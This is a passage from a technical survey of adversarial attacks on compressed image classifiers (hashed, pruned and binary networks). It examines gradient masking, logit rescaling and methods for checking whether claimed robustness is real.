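S_i = ∂F_t/∂x_i · |Σ_{o≠t} ∂F_o/∂x_i| otherwise

F_t is the network's output for the wrong class, t, and the sums run over all the other classes. A pixel scores highly if brightening it raises the output for t and lowers the rest. Softmax outputs add up to 1, so whatever t gains the others lose, and the score is the square of F_t's derivative if that derivative is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a derivative of 0.2 gives a score of 0.04, and a derivative of −0.2 gives zero. The attacker changes the pixels with the highest scores, so the budget is a number of pixels instead of an ε.

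Both attacks run inside the same loop:

1. Pick a random image and record the network's prediction.
2. Compute the gradient at that image.
3. Build a perturbation with the current ε or number of pixels, and add it to the image.
4. Run the network on the result.
5. If the prediction has changed, count a success. If not, raise ε or the number of pixels and return to step 3, or give up once the limit is reached.

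For HFGSM, this means pushing the image further at each step in one fixed direction. The loop's one advantage over a single full-size step is that it records a success even if the prediction changes at ε = 0.2 and changes back at 0.3. But the loop always uses the gradient of the unmodified image, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient after each step.

### Results on MNIST

The original network had two convolutional layers with 64 and 128 filters, a fully connected layer of 512 units and ten outputs. Liu and colleagues made hashed versions with compression from 1/8 to 1/64. Clean accuracy was 99.25 percent at 1/8 and hardly lower at 1/64.

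At every ε from 0.1 to 0.5, HFGSM fooled the original network most often, and its success rate fell as compression rose, though never by more than 30 percent. At ε = 0.5, the success rate was 95.81 percent on the original and 87.99 percent on average. HJSMA gave the same ordering at each number of pixels. This surprised Liu and colleagues, who had expected networks with fewer parameters to be more sensitive to small changes in the input.

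The pattern is consistent, but it is weaker evidence than the number of comparisons suggests, because all five budgets use the same few networks. A network that happened to be hard to fool at one budget would probably be hard to fool at the others. The hash function is also random, so another draw would give a different network. The draw hardly affects clean accuracy, though it might affect attack success more. Lin, Song and Yang (2019), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Hashing-Based Neural Nets*, trained hashed MNIST networks from 50 random seeds, and at 1/64 the error rate averaged 2.80 percent with a standard deviation of 0.09 points.

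The result at ε = 0.5 also shows how weak the attack was. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every pixel mid-grey and erase the digit. The network must still assign the grey image a class, say "8". This changes the prediction for every digit that the network did not already classify as an 8, about nine in ten, without computing a gradient. HFGSM had the same budget but a slightly lower average success rate. It therefore failed against at least one of the hashed networks on images where a plain grey square would have succeeded.

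### Larger weights and smaller gradients

Liu and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to larger weights. In the original network, nearly all the weights lay between about −0.1 and 0.1. The range was roughly twice as wide at 1/16 and four times as wide at 1/64. They argue that a network with few distinct weights needs larger ones to keep its activations balanced and its accuracy close to the original's.

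Larger weights produce larger logits, which make the softmax more confident. The input gradient of a single layer is a sum of weights times errors. When the network is confident and correct, every error is close to zero, so the gradient can shrink even though the weights have grown.

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the correct class has a share of 0.67 and an error of −0.33. Multiplying the weights by four gives logits of 8, 4 and 0, a share of 0.98 and an error of −0.018. The error is 18 times smaller, which more than offsets the fourfold increase in the weights. The effect is far stronger when the network is already confident. If the correct class leads its nearest rival by 9, the rival's share is about 10⁻⁴, and multiplying the weights by four raises the lead to 36 and cuts that share to about 10⁻¹⁶.

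The measured gradients fit this account. The share of gradients with a size between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 fell from about 68 percent in the original to 19 percent at 1/64. The share between 10⁻²⁵ and 10⁻¹⁵ rose from about 1 to 32 percent.

This explanation of the attack results is incomplete, however. Liu and colleagues derive it only for the output layer and call it rough. Weight range, gradient size and attack success all changed together as compression rose, which does not establish that any one of them caused another. HFGSM also uses only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of 10⁻¹⁶ should in principle work as well as one of 0.1. Liu and colleagues nevertheless built on the idea with a defence they named gradient inhibition, which deliberately enlarges the weights.

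It is also doubtful that hashed networks need larger weights. Desai and Shrivastava (2023), in *In defense of parameter sharing for model-compression*, point to a different cause, the training procedure. If 64 connections share a value and their gradients agree, the gradients add up and each connection moves 64 times as far in one training step as it would on its own. Desai and Shrivastava prove that the range of learning rates at which gradient descent is guaranteed to converge shrinks accordingly, from

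0 < η < 2/L to 0 < η < 2/(n_max · L)

Here η is the learning rate, L limits how fast the gradient of the training loss can change, and n_max is the number of connections in the largest group. This assumes the device does not rescale the shared values. An engineer who keeps the original network's learning rate may therefore get larger weights simply because the steps are too large.

Their experiments support this. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with ROAST, an earlier method of random sharing. In one setting, the norm of the trained weights, a measure of their overall size, rose from 64 at 1.33-fold compression to 248 at 100-fold. With their own method, which scales the gradients down to compensate, it fell from 56 to 48. The two methods were about equally accurate at 100-fold compression (75.5 and 75.2 percent), so the larger weights did not noticeably improve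 accuracy.

The comparison with Liu's networks is inexact. ROAST makes the problem worse by sharing values across layers and multiplying them by a different factor in each, although Desai and Shrivastava note that Chen's hashed networks have it too. ResNet-20 also normalises its activations between layers, so large weights need not make it more confident. Still, if weight size made Liu's hashed networks harder to attack, the benefit may come from the training recipe and disappear with a better one.

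### The missing transfer test

Liu and colleagues do not report testing adversarial inputs made for the original network on a hashed copy, although their attacker has both networks and the test would have taken almost no extra work.

The test would have been informative because it does not use the hashed network's gradients. If the original network's adversarial inputs had fooled the 1/64 network more often than HFGSM did, HFGSM's low success would have been a failure of the attack and not evidence of robustness. If the transferred inputs had also failed, the case for robustness would have been somewhat stronger but not conclusive. A hashed network learns its own weights, so attacks may transfer to it from the original no better than they do between two separately trained networks. Zhao and colleagues found such transfer to be rare between small digit classifiers. *Understanding the Interactions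 between Adversarial Attacks and Neural Network Compression* (2019) reports transfer tests for pruned and quantised networks.

A stronger direct attack would also have helped, and both PGD and attacks that need no gradients were already available in 2017. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that appear to resist even iterative attacks only because following the gradient fails to raise the loss. Very small gradients are an obvious reason to check for this.

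The paper's evidence that hashing lowers attack success is also limited because it comes only from MNIST. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a simple classifier can get almost all of them right. The paper uses CIFAR-10 only to test gradient inhibition on four ordinary networks.

### What theory says about hashed weight matrices

A compressed layer could be robust because it ignores most of the perturbations an attacker can make. The rank of its weight matrix shows whether it does. For example, a layer with 784 inputs and a weight matrix of rank 7 responds to only seven independent combinations of pixels, so any perturbation that leaves those seven unchanged does not affect the layer's output.

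Hashing does not lower the rank in this way. A layer that connects 784 pixels to 1,000 units has 784,000 connections, and at 1/64 it stores 12,250 values. Lin and colleagues built a rival network with about the same storage by squeezing the pixels through seven intermediate units, which limits the rank to 7. The hashed matrix almost certainly has the full rank of 784, because the grouping is random. Lin and colleagues cite a theorem for square matrices of size n whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability:

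P(full rank) ≥ 1 − (1/√2 + o(1))ⁿ

The o(1) term vanishes as n grows. Without it, the chance that a matrix of size 100 lacks full rank would be at most about 10⁻¹⁵. If a layer uses random signs and stores a single non-zero value, its weight matrix is a constant multiple of such a matrix. Lin and colleagues argue that the result extends to more stored values.

The theorem is about random matrices, and training adjusts the stored values to the grouping, so trained networks need a separate check. Lin and colleagues calculated the singular values of the weight matrices in their 50 trained networks. The largest singular value, σ_max, and the smallest, σ_min, limit how much a layer can stretch or shrink a perturbation:

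σ_min · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖Vδ‖₂ ≤ σ_max · ‖δ‖₂

where V is the first layer's weight matrix and ‖ ‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. None of the singular values was very close to zero or very large. Every change to the image therefore reaches the hidden units of a hashed network. If such a network is robust, the reason must lie further on.

Full rank also seems to help accuracy. At 1/64, the hashed networks had an error rate of 2.80 percent, compared with 5.03 percent for the networks with seven intermediate units.

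Lin and colleagues also analyse a related method, random sketching, which does start from the original weights. It replaces the product Wx with WSᵀSx, where S is a random matrix with fewer rows than columns. In the simplest version, S gives each pixel a random sign, assigns it to a slot and adds up the signed pixels in each slot. They prove that if S has enough rows, the sketched network's output stays within a chosen error of the original's for all inputs of limited size from a low-dimensional subspace. The result extends to inputs on smooth curved surfaces, a more realistic model of natural images.

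This guarantee is a rigorous version of the assumption that f(WX) ≈ f(φ(W)X) on normal data, and like that assumption, it does not cover perturbed images, which may lie outside the subspace. Suppose two pixels share a slot and have the same sign. If an attacker brightens one and darkens the other by the same amount, their sum does not change, so the sketched network's output stays the same, although the original's may change. Conversely, if the original network's output does not depend on a corner pixel that shares a slot with an important one, changing the corner pixel affects only the sketched network. Each network can therefore have weaknesses that the other lacks, even if both give the same output on every normal image.

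In a hashed network, by contrast, each hidden unit groups the pixels differently. Two pixel changes that cancel out for one unit will not cancel out for most others, so the matrix keeps its full rank.

The other theorem by Lin and colleagues concerns training a network with one hidden layer on random Gaussian inputs. They show that the training loss near the best weights is shaped like a bowl, much as in an ordinary network, but steeper. The curvature grows in proportion to the average number of connections per stored value, which agrees with the shrinking range of learning rates that Desai and Shrivastava found. The theorem covers only changes to the weights, so it gives no bound on how much the loss can change when an attacker alters the input.

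### Hashing since 2018

*Model Compression Hardens Deep Neural Networks* later proposed hash compression as a lightweight defence against several types of attack, on the grounds that existing defences stop only some attacks or require complete retraining. It names two conditions that make adversarial inputs less effective, a "defensive decision boundary" and a "small gradient". The first could provide real robustness, because moving the boundary between classes changes which inputs the network gets wrong, but the second is the same doubtful mechanism as in 2018.

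Research on the robustness of compressed networks has mostly moved on to pruning and quantisation, partly because few engineers use hashing. Hashing scatters the connections that share a value at random across the layer, so the processor has to read from scattered places in memory. *Structured Multi Hashing for Model Compression* (2020) attributes hashing's slow speed and limited adoption to this. A hashed network also needs as many multiplications as the original. Desai and Shrivastava say that no one has yet developed a way to introduce sharing after training, so the alarm company could not simply hash the network already on its server.

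Random sharing has done better where memory is the main constraint. Desai and Shrivastava mention recommendation systems in which it shrank 100-gigabyte tables to 10 megabytes without loss of quality. In more than 1,300 runs on image classifiers, they also found that at high compression it beat every pruning method they tried. Baktash and colleagues judged it less favourably on small digit networks. Desai and Shrivastava's comparison covers memory and accuracy, not adversarial inputs.

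*Uni-LoRA* (2025) applies the same idea to fine-tuning. It builds on LoRA, which leaves a large model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Uni-LoRA divides these additional weights into random groups, each with one shared value. Liu's results are weak evidence about such a model, because Uni-LoRA hashes only the additional weights and keeps the original ones at full size.

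## When gradients vanish and a network only looks robust

The very small gradients in Liu's hashed networks may be a sign of gradient masking, where gradients are useless to an attacker but adversarial inputs still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. Compression can cause masking by accident, so a compressed network may pass a robustness test without being robust.

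### The error signal and the Jacobian

The input gradient of a deep network is a product of two factors:

∇ₓL = Σ_k (p_k − t_k) · ∇ₓz_k

The differences p_k − t_k make up the error signal, which many papers write as p − y. It measures how far the softmax probabilities are from the correct answer. The derivatives ∇ₓz_k make up the Jacobian, the table of how fast each logit changes with each pixel. If either the error signal or the Jacobian is zero, the gradient is zero too.

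The Jacobian vanishes when an operation between the pixels and the logits is flat. Rounded activations have this effect, and so do units that output zero for every nearby image. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a paper on the security of language models on local devices, warns that the flat steps in heavily quantised networks give a false sense of security by making gradients vanish.

The error signal vanishes when the network is very confident and correct. Confidence is a poor guide to robustness, though. Suppose there are two classes, the correct class 1 and its rival 2, and that the logits change linearly with the pixels. The smallest L∞ change that reverses the prediction is then

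ε* = (z_1 − z_2) / ‖∇ₓ(z_1 − z_2)‖₁

The numerator is the margin, the correct class's lead over its rival. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the margin's derivatives with respect to the pixels. A margin of 120 and a denominator of 2,000 give ε* = 0.06. Multiplying all the logits by 0.05 reduces the margin to 6 and the denominator to 100, so ε* is still 0.06. Larger logits make a network more confident, but they make it more robust only if the margin grows by a larger factor than the denominator.

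### Rounding errors in a confident network

With two classes, the error signal is −p_2 for the correct class and p_2 for the rival, where p_2 = 1/(1 + exp(margin)). Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent both values at every margin.

| Margin | Exact size of the error | Correct class's entry in 32 bits | Rival's entry in 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0025 | −0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
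| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 60 | 8.8 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0 | 8.8 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 120 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³ | 0 | 0 |

The correct class's entry becomes zero first because the computer calculates it as p_1 − 1. Just below 1, 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so above a margin of about 17, p_1 rounds to exactly 1 and the difference is zero. The rival's entry stays nonzero at larger margins because floating-point numbers are much closer together near zero. It starts to lose precision at a margin of about 87, where it drops below 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest number the format stores with full accuracy. It rounds to zero only above a margin of about 103, because the smallest positive number in the format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

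At logit margins between 17 and 103, the gradient is nonzero but can point the wrong way. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the correct class's logit at a rate of 0.5 and the rival's at a rate of 0.2. The attacker should darken the pixel, since brightening it widens the margin. But if the correct class's entry has rounded to zero, only the rival's rate of 0.2 remains, and FGSM brightens the pixel.

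Gradients can vanish in practice even without compression or a defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained several classifiers to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on ballot papers, then ran PGD on 500 images of each kind. For a ResNet-20, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero on all 1,000 images. For a small convolutional network, it was zero on all 500 filled bubbles but on none of the empty ones. The small network gave the wrong class an average probability of about 10⁻²¹ on the empty bubbles, which is well within the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers.

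### Rescaling the logits

An attacker can restore the gradient with temperature scaling, which means multiplying the logits by a constant β between 0 and 1 before computing the gradient. This keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class doesn't change. With β = 0.05, the margin of 120 becomes 6, and the error rises from zero to 0.0025.

The rescaled gradient is

∇ₓL(β) = β · Σ_k (p_k(β) − t_k) · ∇ₓz_k

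where p_k(β) are the softmax shares of the rescaled logits. A large β leaves the error signal at zero, while a very small one shrinks the whole gradient through the factor in front. With two classes, the product is largest when the rescaled margin is about 1.28, so for a margin of 120 the best β is about 0.011. FGSM does not need the best value, because any β that avoids the rounding gives the correct signs. With more classes the choice matters more, since β also affects how much each rival contributes to the gradient.

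Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out the best scale for the logits for any number of classes and recalculated it at every step of PGD. They tested a CIFAR-10 network from an earlier defence based on "neural level sets". Ordinary PGD lowered its accuracy only from 81.30 to 79.12 percent, but PGD with rescaled logits lowered it to 40.12 percent. This was close to the 39.77 percent under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that took at least 4,900 steps instead of 100. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) had already found that nearly all of this network's gradient entries vanished, and that dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective again.

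Such a large error is unusual. For the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested with the same L∞ budget, rescaling lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points. Rescaling also does not fix every failing attack. One of these networks still had a robust accuracy of 47.05 percent after rescaling, but only 39.76 percent under AutoAttack.

### Do small gradients protect hashed networks?

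Liu and colleagues attributed the lower attack success on hashed networks to larger weights and hence smaller gradients. But larger weights also make the logits change faster with the pixels. If all the weights in the last layer grow fourfold, the margin and its slopes also grow fourfold, so the distance to the nearest misclassified input stays the same.

HFGSM uses only the signs of the gradients, so small gradients should not weaken it unless they are exactly zero. Rounding error could still explain part of the hashed networks' resistance to the attack. If the Jacobian's entries are of ordinary size, the gradients of 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻¹⁵ that were common in the most compressed network imply logit margins of roughly 35 to 58. In this range, the correct class's entry in the loss gradient with respect to the logits rounds to zero, so HFGSM may have pushed some pixels the wrong way. Liu and colleagues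 could have tested this by multiplying the logits by 0.1 before computing the gradient, but they do not report doing so.

### Gradient inhibition

Instead, they turned the effect into a defence. Gradient inhibition moves every weight in a layer away from zero by a fixed amount τ:

w′ = w + τ · sign(w)

With τ = 0.1, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.12 and a weight of −0.1 becomes −0.2. The engineer changes the weights once, after training, and doesn't need to retrain the network. Liu and colleagues used this method near the output, typically in the last fully connected layer, which has relatively few weights and strongly influences the gradient. Clean accuracy hardly changed for τ between 0.1 and 0.5.

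Liu and colleagues report that on MNIST, with ε = 0.5, a τ of 0.1 cut the average attack success rate from 87.99 to 4.77 percent. The original network benefited most, its rate falling from 95.81 to 1.24 percent. On CIFAR-10, the average over four ordinary networks fell from 86.74 to 4.64 percent. These tests used only the FGSM and HFGSM attacks.

Gradient masking explains these figures well. Suppose every weight in the last layer has a size of 0.05. Then a τ of 0.1 triples the weights and, ignoring any biases, the logits. The network classifies every image as before, including every adversarial one. But a margin of 35 becomes 105, and both entries of the error signal round to zero. FGSM adds ε times the sign of the gradient, which is now zero, so it returns the image unchanged at any budget. Real weights vary in size, so gradient inhibition shifts the boundary between classes somewhat, but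 the stable clean accuracy suggests that the shift is small. Most of the measured gradients also approached zero as τ increased, which is consistent with masking.

The case is even stronger at the MNIST budget of ε = 0.5, where replacing the image with a plain grey square succeeds about nine times in ten. No classifier with good clean accuracy can therefore keep a competent attacker's success rate down to 1.24 percent. That figure shows that FGSM failed and is almost no evidence of how robust the network is.

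An attacker with access to the weights could also undo the defence. After gradient inhibition, no weight in the layer lies between −τ and τ, so the attacker can estimate τ from the gap around zero and subtract it from the magnitude of each weight to restore the original layer. Most adversarial inputs computed on the restored network should also work on the defended one, because the two networks have nearly the same decision boundaries.

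Liu and Wen extended the defence in a journal article published online in 2021, *Model Compression Hardens Deep Neural Networks*. They combined hashing with versions of gradient inhibition that randomise the gradient as well as suppress it. They report that the attack success rate still fell greatly in tests against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get around it.

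This answers the most obvious objection to the 2018 tests, but it does not show that the defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. One was an ensemble of networks with different numerical precisions, which they broke by slightly changing the loss function. Randomising the gradient is also a known form of gradient masking, and an attacker can often defeat it by averaging the gradient over many random draws. No independent group appears to have published a re-test of gradient inhibition. Until one does, the 2018 success rates are poor evidence of robustness, and how much the later rates show depends on how strong the designers' own attacks were.

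### Pruning with larger logits

In *Defending DNN Adversarial Attacks with Pruning and Logits Augmentation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a defence inspired by gradient inhibition. They pruned a network to a seventh of its size and then multiplied the last layer's weights by a constant. Apart from the constants added to the logits, this multiplication only rescales the logits, so it cannot remove any adversarial inputs.

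Yet the multiplication almost stopped FGSM. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, the attack succeeded on 20.2 percent of images against the pruned network before the multiplication. Afterwards, it succeeded on 1.1 percent, whether ε was 0.1, 0.15 or 0.25. A working attack gets stronger as ε grows, so the constant rate suggests that FGSM had stopped working.

The size of the perturbations on CIFAR-10 is a further sign of vanishing gradients. At ε = 0.1, their average Euclidean size was 5.43 for the pruned network but 1.42 after the multiplication. FGSM changes every pixel that has a non-zero gradient by the full budget, except pixels already at the edge of the allowed range. The much smaller average therefore means that many pixels did not change at all, as one would expect if their gradients were exactly zero. On MNIST, the average perturbation did not shrink.

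The same tests included an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (C&W) that uses the differences between logits directly, so it still works when the softmax is saturated. Multiplying the weights, which had protected against FGSM, lowered the success rate of C&W only from 96.97 to 95.93 percent on MNIST and from 85.0 to 83.9 percent on CIFAR-10. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence is less effective against C&W when the attacker knows the whole network.

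### Binary networks

The best evidence of gradient masking in compressed networks comes from binary networks, which store every weight as +1 or −1. In 2018, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa claimed that networks with quantised weights resist gradient-based attacks better. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) tested this claim in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, using CIFAR-10, 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. They compared ordinary PGD with a version that rescales the logits and with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The table gives accuracy in percent.

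| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | Square Attack | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, original | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 21.45 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16, original | 93.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 1.98 | 0.00 |
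| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 16.67 | 0.01 |

Under ordinary PGD alone, binarising VGG-16 appears to raise its robust accuracy from almost nothing to 78 percent. Rescaled PGD removed practically all of this apparent gain on the same networks with the same budget.

Gupta and Ajanthan choose β in two ways. The first method sets it to the inverse of the Jacobian's average singular value, so that the rescaled Jacobian neither stretches nor shrinks a signal much on average, then keeps the correct class's share at least 0.01 below 1. The second picks the β for each image that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the input. The rescaled results in the table come from the first method, but both reduced accuracy to nearly zero. However, a badly chosen constant can be worse than no rescaling. On networks with adversarial training, a fixed β of 0.1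 weakened PGD.

The binary ResNet-18 also shows why large logits do not protect a network. The average singular value of its Jacobian was 35.3, compared with 8.1 for the original, so its logits changed on average more than four times as fast with the input. A larger margin between its logits therefore did not necessarily mean that a larger change to the image was needed to cause an error.

Rescaling also made FGSM more effective, lowering this network's accuracy from 40.49 to 3.46 percent. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so some signs must have changed. Gupta and Ajanthan conclude that entries that had been exactly zero became non-zero, and their measurements support this. They calculated the Euclidean length of the vector of gradient signs. With 3,072 pixel values per image, this length is about 55.4 if no entry is zero. The average was 55.5 for the original network and 43.9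 for the binary one, which implies that about 21 to 37 percent of the binary network's gradient entries were zero.

Exact zeros cannot be the full explanation, because the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations also averaged 55.5, yet rescaling cut its accuracy from 8.57 to 0.03 percent. One possible reason is that losing the correct-class entry produces wrong signs. Another is that rescaling brings more of the rival classes into the gradient.

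When Gupta and Ajanthan trained the networks adversarially, most of the measured robustness was real. Rescaling lowered the original ResNet-18's accuracy from 48.73 to 47.17 percent, and that of three versions with binary weights by no more than two points. The binary versions ended up between 39 and 42 percent, so they were less robust than the original.

These findings do not necessarily apply to milder compression. Gupta and Ajanthan studied only binary networks. Fully binary networks perform poorly on ImageNet, so engineers usually keep the first and last layers at full precision for that dataset. Networks of that kind showed no masking, and ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks defeated them completely. Rehman and Shafique also found no masking in their 8-bit networks.

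### How to check for masking

Most of the standard checks compare attacks whose relative strength one can predict. If the attack that should be stronger does worse, it is probably not working properly. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients do better than direct attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100 percent success.
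- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial inputs that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not produce more errors.

Running PGD for more steps and from more starting points is useful for the same reason. The binary ResNet-18 with full-precision activations failed most of the checks that Gupta and Ajanthan report:

| Check | What a working attack should do | Result for the binary ResNet-18 |
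|---|---|---|
| More steps | Do at least as well | PGD did not improve |
| Random restarts | Improve only slightly | Accuracy fell from 26.98 to 17.91 percent |
| Larger budget | Cause more errors | It did |
| Gradient-free attack | Do no better than the direct attack | Square Attack left 0.41 percent, direct PGD 26.98 |
| Transfer attack | Do no better than the direct attack | Inputs from the full-precision network worked better |

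The budget check did not detect the problem, and Gupta and Ajanthan suspect that the random step at the start of PGD is the reason. A bigger budget allows a bigger random step, which can cause more errors even if the gradient is useless.

Comparison with a gradient-free attack can also fail to reveal gradient masking. On the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations, accuracy was 21.45 percent under Square Attack and 8.57 percent under ordinary PGD. PGD was the stronger attack, as expected for a network without masking, and it took restarts and rescaling to show that it was underperforming. A transfer attack can fail because the two networks have different weaknesses, so its failure does not prove that the direct attack was sound.

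Popovic and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to the common practice of using the five signs as a test. They studied defences that add random noise to the network, and found that a defence can pass every check and still owe its apparent robustness to masking. Passing all the checks is therefore only weak evidence against masking, although failing one is good evidence of it.

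It also helps to check a compressed network's gradients directly. Mahmood and colleagues recorded whether the largest entry of the gradient was exactly zero at each step of PGD. This check takes almost no extra computation, but it misses non-zero gradients with the wrong signs. An engineer can catch many of these by repeating the attack with rescaled logits or a loss that uses the logits directly, as Mahmood and colleagues did to overcome the masking in their ballot classifiers. If robust accuracy then drops sharply, the earlier figure was too high.

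## What pruning does to robustness

Pruning adds no steps between the pixels and the loss, so a direct attack can usually follow a pruned network's gradient as well as the original's. Published results still range from clear gains in robustness to clear losses. Weak attacks, different amounts of pruning and changes in the training procedure explain much of this disagreement. Except where noted, the networks compared below were not adversarially trained.

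### The norm of a layer

The case for pruning starts from how much a layer can enlarge a perturbation. If f replaces negative numbers with zero, then

‖f(W(x + δ)) − f(Wx)‖∞ ≤ ‖W‖∞ · ‖δ‖∞

The left side is the largest change in any of the layer's activations. On the right, ‖δ‖∞ is at most ε for the first layer, and ‖W‖∞ is the largest row sum, which is the largest total of the absolute values of the weights entering any one unit. The function f drops out because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart.

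Deleting a weight removes a term from one row sum, so before fine-tuning, pruning can lower ‖W‖∞ but never raise it. For the unit with 784 weights in the earlier example, removing the half with the smallest magnitudes cuts the row sum by a fifth. The limit on the combined amplification of successive layers is the product of their norms. If pruning lowers the norm of each of ten layers by a tenth, this limit falls to 35 percent of its old value.

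Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, build on a guarantee of this kind. In simplified form, the network keeps predicting class y as long as, for every other class k,

ε < (z_y − z_k) / (‖c_y − c_k‖₁ · Π_l ‖W_l‖∞)

The numerator is the margin on the normal image. The vectors c_y and c_k hold the last layer's weights for the two classes, and the product runs over the earlier layers. Guo and colleagues prove that removing more weights at random lowers an upper bound on the network's expected sensitivity. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, likewise argue that smaller layer norms let a network tolerate larger perturbations.

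The argument has gaps. Pruning also changes the margin, and if the margin shrinks as fast as the norms, robustness doesn't improve. Engineers delete small weights rather than random ones, which lowers the norms less, and fine-tuning can enlarge the weights that remain. When perturbations are measured by Euclidean length, deleting a weight can even raise the layer's norm. A layer with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretches every perturbation by a factor of 1.41, but if the −1 becomes 0, the largest stretch is 1.62.

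Lost capacity could do harm by shrinking the margin. Suppose a heavily pruned network still classifies an image correctly, but its margin has fallen from 6 to 1. Clean accuracy does not change, but if the norms stay the same, the guaranteed budget falls to a sixth of what it was.

### Sensitivity in a few directions

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that robustness depends on how the weights are distributed as well as on their overall size. They measure size with the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The three layers in this table each have four inputs, four units and the same Frobenius norm.

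| Weights in the layer | Non-zero weights | Frobenius norm | Largest row sum | Largest change in a unit's sum at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 16 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| A single 1 in each row | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Four 1s in one row, 0 elsewhere | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |

Both sparse layers have lost three quarters of their weights. Spreading the zeros over all the units halves the worst-case change, while setting every weight in three units to zero doubles it. The comparison assumes that the remaining weights grow enough to keep the Frobenius norm constant, which may or may not happen during fine-tuning.

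The theory covers layers that come close to this kind of concentration without containing exact zeros. Take a list of numbers θ and let θ_k be the same list with all but its k largest entries set to zero. The list is highly compressible if a small k leaves only a small relative error:

ρ = ‖θ − θ_k‖ / ‖θ‖

For neuron-level compressibility, θ lists the row sums of a layer, so a few units dominate. For spectral compressibility, θ lists the singular values, so the layer amplifies a few directions much more than the rest. Barsbey and colleagues also use a spread s, defined so that the k-th largest entry is 1 − s times the largest. For a layer with h inputs and h units, they prove that

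‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − ρ)/(1 − s) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

Here ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value, earlier written σ_max. The limit rises when fewer directions dominate (small k), when little lies outside them (small ρ), or when one of them is much stronger than the others (large s).

This limit can be very loose. Suppose h is 100 and the Frobenius norm is 10. With 100 equal singular values, each is 1 and the formula gives exactly 1. With four equal singular values and the rest zero, each is 5, but the formula gives 25. That is no help, because the largest singular value can never exceed the Frobenius norm of 10. A lower limit from the same paper supports the argument better:

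‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − hρ²)/k) · ‖W‖_F

It gives exactly 1 and 5 in the two cases. At a fixed Frobenius norm, concentrating a layer in a few directions makes it amplify some perturbations more.

The neuron-level formula has an extra term for sparsity within each row. If k units have equal row sums, the other units are empty and no unit has more than m non-zero weights, it reduces to

‖W‖∞ ≤ (√(h·m) / k) · ‖W‖_F

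Removing single weights improves robustness because it lowers m, but removing whole units lowers k and makes the network less robust. In experiments by Barsbey and colleagues, a penalty that pushed single weights towards zero offset the harm from neuron-level compressibility under L∞ attacks, but not the harm from spectral compressibility under Euclidean attacks.

For a network that separates two classes, the layer limits combine into a bound on the loss under attack:

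loss under attack ≤ normal loss + ε · L · ‖C‖

L is the product of the layer limits and of alignment factors no larger than 1. These factors matter because a direction that one layer amplifies does little damage if the next layer does not respond to it. C contains the weights of the last layer. Both losses are averages over the data.

### Testing the theory

To test the bound, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and varied how many singular values each layer could use. The bound correlated with the actual rise in loss at 0.947 but was about ten times too high. It therefore ranks these networks well but does not predict how much an attack will raise the loss.

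To test the mechanism further, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with 400 hidden units on MNIST. They held the first layer's Frobenius norm constant and used a penalty to concentrate its singular values. Accuracy under attack fell sharply, and the perturbations aligned more closely with the layer's dominant singular directions.

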